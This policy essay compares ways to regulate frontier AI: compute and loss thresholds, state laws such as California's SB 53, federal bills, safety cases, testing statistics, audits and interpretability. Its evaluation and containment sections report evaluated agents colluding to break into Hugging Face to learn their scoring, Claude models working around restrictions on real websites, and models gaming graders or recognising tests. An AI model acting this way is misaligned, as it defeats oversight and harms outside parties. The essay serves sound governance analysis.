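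A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including models that are nowhere near the frontier. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the class as the most advanced models at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact, which suggests raising it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) suggests a reason to lower it, because it includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future.

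### A limit on loss instead

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of this drift, because loss measures what the training achieved rather than what went into it. It would still miss whatever happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

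Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models whose weights are public, those with the same loss improved about 52% as fast as the best such models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because the companies would move money and staff into reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also treats the omission of reinforcement learning as a drawback, though he supports work on shared measures. California's compute total does include reinforcement learning.

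Loss per token is also awkward to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 700 on the same document. One that divides the document into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.54. Regulators could correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead.

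Deliberate evasion would be harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

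### Deciding what belongs in the class

A more basic problem with limits on capability is that someone has to build and test a system to find out whether it outperforms all humans at nearly everything. The main reason for a ban was to avoid relying on such a test. MIRI and Aguirre both use compute as a substitute, but a fixed compute limit allows more capable systems as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which addresses the cause of this drift but would require governments to police research as well as chips.

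The word "superintelligence" has no settled meaning either. In September 2026 a US executive order rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A ban that used the word in that sense would cover any AI system, including a spam filter. Even under the campaigners' definition, inspectors would have to decide how many weaknesses keep a system out of the class. For example, a system might beat every human at mathematics but be worse than most people at planning a house move.

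Agency is hard to define because it often depends on the software around the model. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, without changing its weights, by writing a short loop that asks it "what should I do next?" and automatically carries out each answer. A ban on agentic models would therefore have to cover this software, much of which other people write after the developer has released the model. Scientist AI has the same weakness, since anyone who can ask it which action would achieve a goal can act on the reply.

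The older industries could mostly avoid these arguments because they grade functions, such as closing the gas valve. The same general model might draft a birthday card, calculate a drug dose for a nurse and write part of the valve's control program. If a regulator graded the model by its most dangerous possible use, nobody could approve it for birthday cards, but the nurse couldn't rely on a grade based on its typical use.

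Regulators can grade each use separately, as the FDA does when it asks for a model's context of use. This works when a hospital or factory chooses the function and is responsible for the result, but it fails when the one choosing is a user who wants a weapon or an agent that finds its own way to complete a task. The proposed bans are mainly meant to prevent these last two cases.

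## Evidence-based rules for frontier models

A legislature that can't define a dangerous type of model can instead make developers show that each model is safe enough. Three American states and the EU have moved in this direction, but none makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model. The state laws also don't set a minimum level of safety for models. They mostly require a company to explain how it judges danger and then do what it said it would.

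### What developers have to show, and to whom

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company with annual revenue above $500 million that develops frontier models must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

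The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The company picks its own danger thresholds and could set them high, but it may not break its own framework or make materially false statements about it. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the law is a management-based rule, like the one that requires meat plants to write their own hazard plans.

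The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than the final one. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a vague outcome rule. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's, but it requires companies to describe their methods "in detail". A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports. That office can also make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so New York's requirements could become more specific without a new law.

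Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is an improvement, but the audits check compliance, so a company could pass every year by faithfully following a weak framework.

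In the EU, a voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including their reasons for judging its risks acceptable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that they must also use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often while there are so few qualified evaluators.

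| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Outside check | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with two exceptions |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
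| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who bears the burden of proof

An aircraft cannot carry passengers until its maker has convinced the regulator to approve it. Doubt therefore counts against the maker, whereas under the state laws on frontier models it mostly favours the developer.

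A company's tests may not settle whether its new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In California, the company could publish its inconclusive results and release the model if its own framework allowed it. To penalise it, the state would have to show that the company had broken its framework, misled the public or failed in one of its reporting duties.

The federal government currently relies on AI companies to cooperate. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models before release. CSIS reports that in spring 2026 a senior White House official spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But the executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme.

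*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would change this. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to aviation regulation because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government-set standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Celeste Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, argues that companies should "show they've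 done their homework" before their models are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If a new model is released every three months, six would be released in that time.

A fourth proposal puts the burden of proof almost entirely on the government. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the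 model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

| Rule or proposal | What happens to a model whose tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Airliner certification, for comparison | The aircraft stays on the ground |
| State laws | The company may release it if its own framework allows |
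| MONITOR Act | It stays unreleased until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | It has to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The company may release it unless the government blocks it |
| Anthropic's draft | The company may release it unless the government wins in court |

A decent argument for involving a court is that a government that can withhold approval can use that power against a company it dislikes, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. But the developer has the model, the test results and the people who understand them. A government lawyer would start with much less and would have to persuade a judge who may never have read a model evaluation. Letting the regulator block a model first and giving the company a quick appeal would address most of the worry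 about abuse, without leaving the model on sale during a trial.

### What a frontier safety case contains

Someone has to decide what counts as proof, whoever bears the burden of providing it. The main candidate is a safety case, also used for driverless cars, in which an argument connects the evidence to a claim that the system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments for advanced AI by the reason the model will not cause a catastrophe. The main types are inability, control and trustworthiness.

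One claim might be that "releasing this model will not noticeably raise the risk of a major cyberattack". An *inability* argument for this claim is that the model isn't good enough at hacking to make a difference. The evidence might be that experts spent weeks trying to get it to break into realistic test networks and failed. This is the easiest kind of argument to check because it doesn't depend on how the model would choose to behave. It does depend on the experts trying hard, since a weak test can miss dangerous abilities.

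Inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, also stop being valid as models improve. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS says the model can find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself, so a developer could not make an inability argument for a model like it.

A *control* argument is that the safeguards around a model would prevent serious harm even if the model were able to cause it and tried to. The evidence comes from determined attempts to defeat the safeguards. The reasoning is much the same as for a run-time monitor on a drone, and so is the danger of shared failures.

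A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could cause the harm but won't. This is the hardest argument to support because the evidence has to cover situations nobody has tried. Developers train models to behave well, but Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*).

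One safety case can use all three arguments, for instance inability for biological weapons and control for cyberattacks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require several parts of a safety case, such as risk assessments and descriptions of precautions, but they don't require a company to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU code's model reports come closer to making that argument. A safety case also needs a reader who tries to find flaws in it, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft showed.

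### What 10,000 harmless answers prove

Suppose a company sends its model 10,000 requests, drawn at random from those its users typically make, and gets no harmful answers. The company can be 95% confident, by the formula for failure-free tests, that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 10,000. A popular chatbot can receive a billion requests in a day, so it could still give up to 300,000 harmful answers daily.

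Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion harmless answers in a row. Computers can test a chatbot much faster than an airline can accumulate flying hours, but a person or another program has to recognise the harmful answers. If the graders notice only half of them, the limit after 10,000 clean tests doubles to 600,000 in a billion.

This is still useful for ordinary harms, such as bad advice about a rash, because most of those 300,000 answers might do little damage. But even one such answer about weapons could cause serious harm.

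Attackers also search for requests that work rather than asking at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the model's safeguards. The 10,000 random requests had only about a 1% chance of including one. An attacker can have a program try millions of variations, keep one that works and post it online. The safeguards might then fail close to 100% of the time for people who copy it.

Companies therefore also pay experts to attack their models. If the experts find nothing in 2,000 hours, that is good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes a lot of work, but not that nobody will manage it. A million users who each spent an hour trying would put in 500 times as many hours, though with less skill.

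### Why a valve or a car is easier to assess

A frontier model has no fixed operating conditions, unlike the gas valve, which works within a known range of pressures, or Waymo's cars, which drive on streets that the company has mapped. A user can paste in a document unlike anything in the tests, or connect the model to a bank account or a laboratory robot. People keep finding new things to ask for, so testers can't draw a representative sample of future requests, and the "typical" requests in the calculation above reflect only past use.

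Frontier models also change often, and as with driverless cars, one version's record is weaker evidence about the next. SB 53 requires a new report when a company substantially modifies a model, but the company's own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. Annual audits will also lag behind. If a company releases a new model every three months, each audit will cover four models, three of which the company may already have replaced.

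A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader.

Regulators therefore have few accepted methods. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that many parts of a national system already exist, including voluntary testing before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. The objection applies equally to the bills in Congress. A regulator that can approve models but has no agreed test will have to rely on judgement, and both the companies and their critics will be able to attack its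 decisions easily.

### Evaluations that did harm

Tests of frontier models caused harm outside the test in 2026, whereas a test of a shut-off valve can't close a valve at another plant. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

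In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

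That was a sensible precaution, but a test without the internet is less like real use, so it provides weaker evidence, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test. Any law that requires more testing should therefore also regulate how companies contain the tests. Anthropic's leaked draft includes provisions on containment failures, which Hashim considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

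### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to a third party. If only the company's own staff and agents use the model, the company never has to publish the report, however capable the model is.

This gap already matters. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

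Anthropic is right about that. Thieves can steal an internal model, and the model may have access to the company's code and computers, or help to build its successor. A rule that applies only at release could even make matters worse, because the harder it is to release a model, the more attractive it becomes to use it only internally. This gap is smaller in aviation, where a manufacturer needs permission even for test flights.

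The state laws partly cover internal use. A company's framework has to address it, and about every three months the company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. The company chooses what to assess. It can specify a different schedule in California, but in New York the new office has to agree to one. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws, so outside researchers can't check them.

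In September 2026 a group of advocacy organisations urged the Senate in a letter to require more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would require this. Its drafters will have to decide when internal use begins, because researchers try out a model throughout its training. SB 53 refers to a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, which is too vague to serve as a deadline. It would be easier to identify when agents running on the model first get access to the company's systems without a person approving each step, which is also roughly when the danger rises.

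### Staged release and incident reports

A company can limit the damage from weak evidence by releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group of customers it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in 100,000, the first million requests should reveal about ten such answers. Staged release reveals much less about attackers, because most of them won't be among the first customers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't release the model in stages, because it can't take the weights back.

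Regulators can learn from incident reports what the tests missed, if the law defines an incident sensibly. California and New York count the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground if nobody was hurt. It might still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but a company could dispute that at length.

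The definition of an incident should not require actual harm. Aviation learns a great deal from near misses, and for catastrophic risks they are the only incidents that can teach us anything before a catastrophe happens. A June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act had a better definition, which did not require actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But that definition left out deception of the developer, which a good definition would also include.

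### Independent audits

Outside audits are supposed to keep companies from being the ones who "grade their own homework", a phrase CSIS quotes from Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers have struggled to require them. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the final versions did not. Pressure for audits now seems to be growing. In addition to the Illinois law, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

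An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. New Zealand's private building inspectors had much the same incentive.

The June draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed stronger audits. Auditors would need a federal licence and would see unredacted documents. They would visit every six months and judge whether a company had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident.

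There may not be enough competent auditors for any of these schemes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for this work does not yet exist, so the government should do the work first and gradually hand it over to firms it has approved. This seems sensible, although the government would compete with the companies for the same few experts.

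### Evidence from inside the model

If tests of behaviour are unreliable, assessors could look at a model's internal workings instead. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a model represent. In principle, they could detect that a model was planning to deceive someone even though its answers looked innocent, and so provide evidence that a trustworthiness argument lacks.

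In the same December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team is shifting towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on models in service, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an assessor could reasonably count a sign of deception against a model and stop to investigate, but should give a clean result much less weight.
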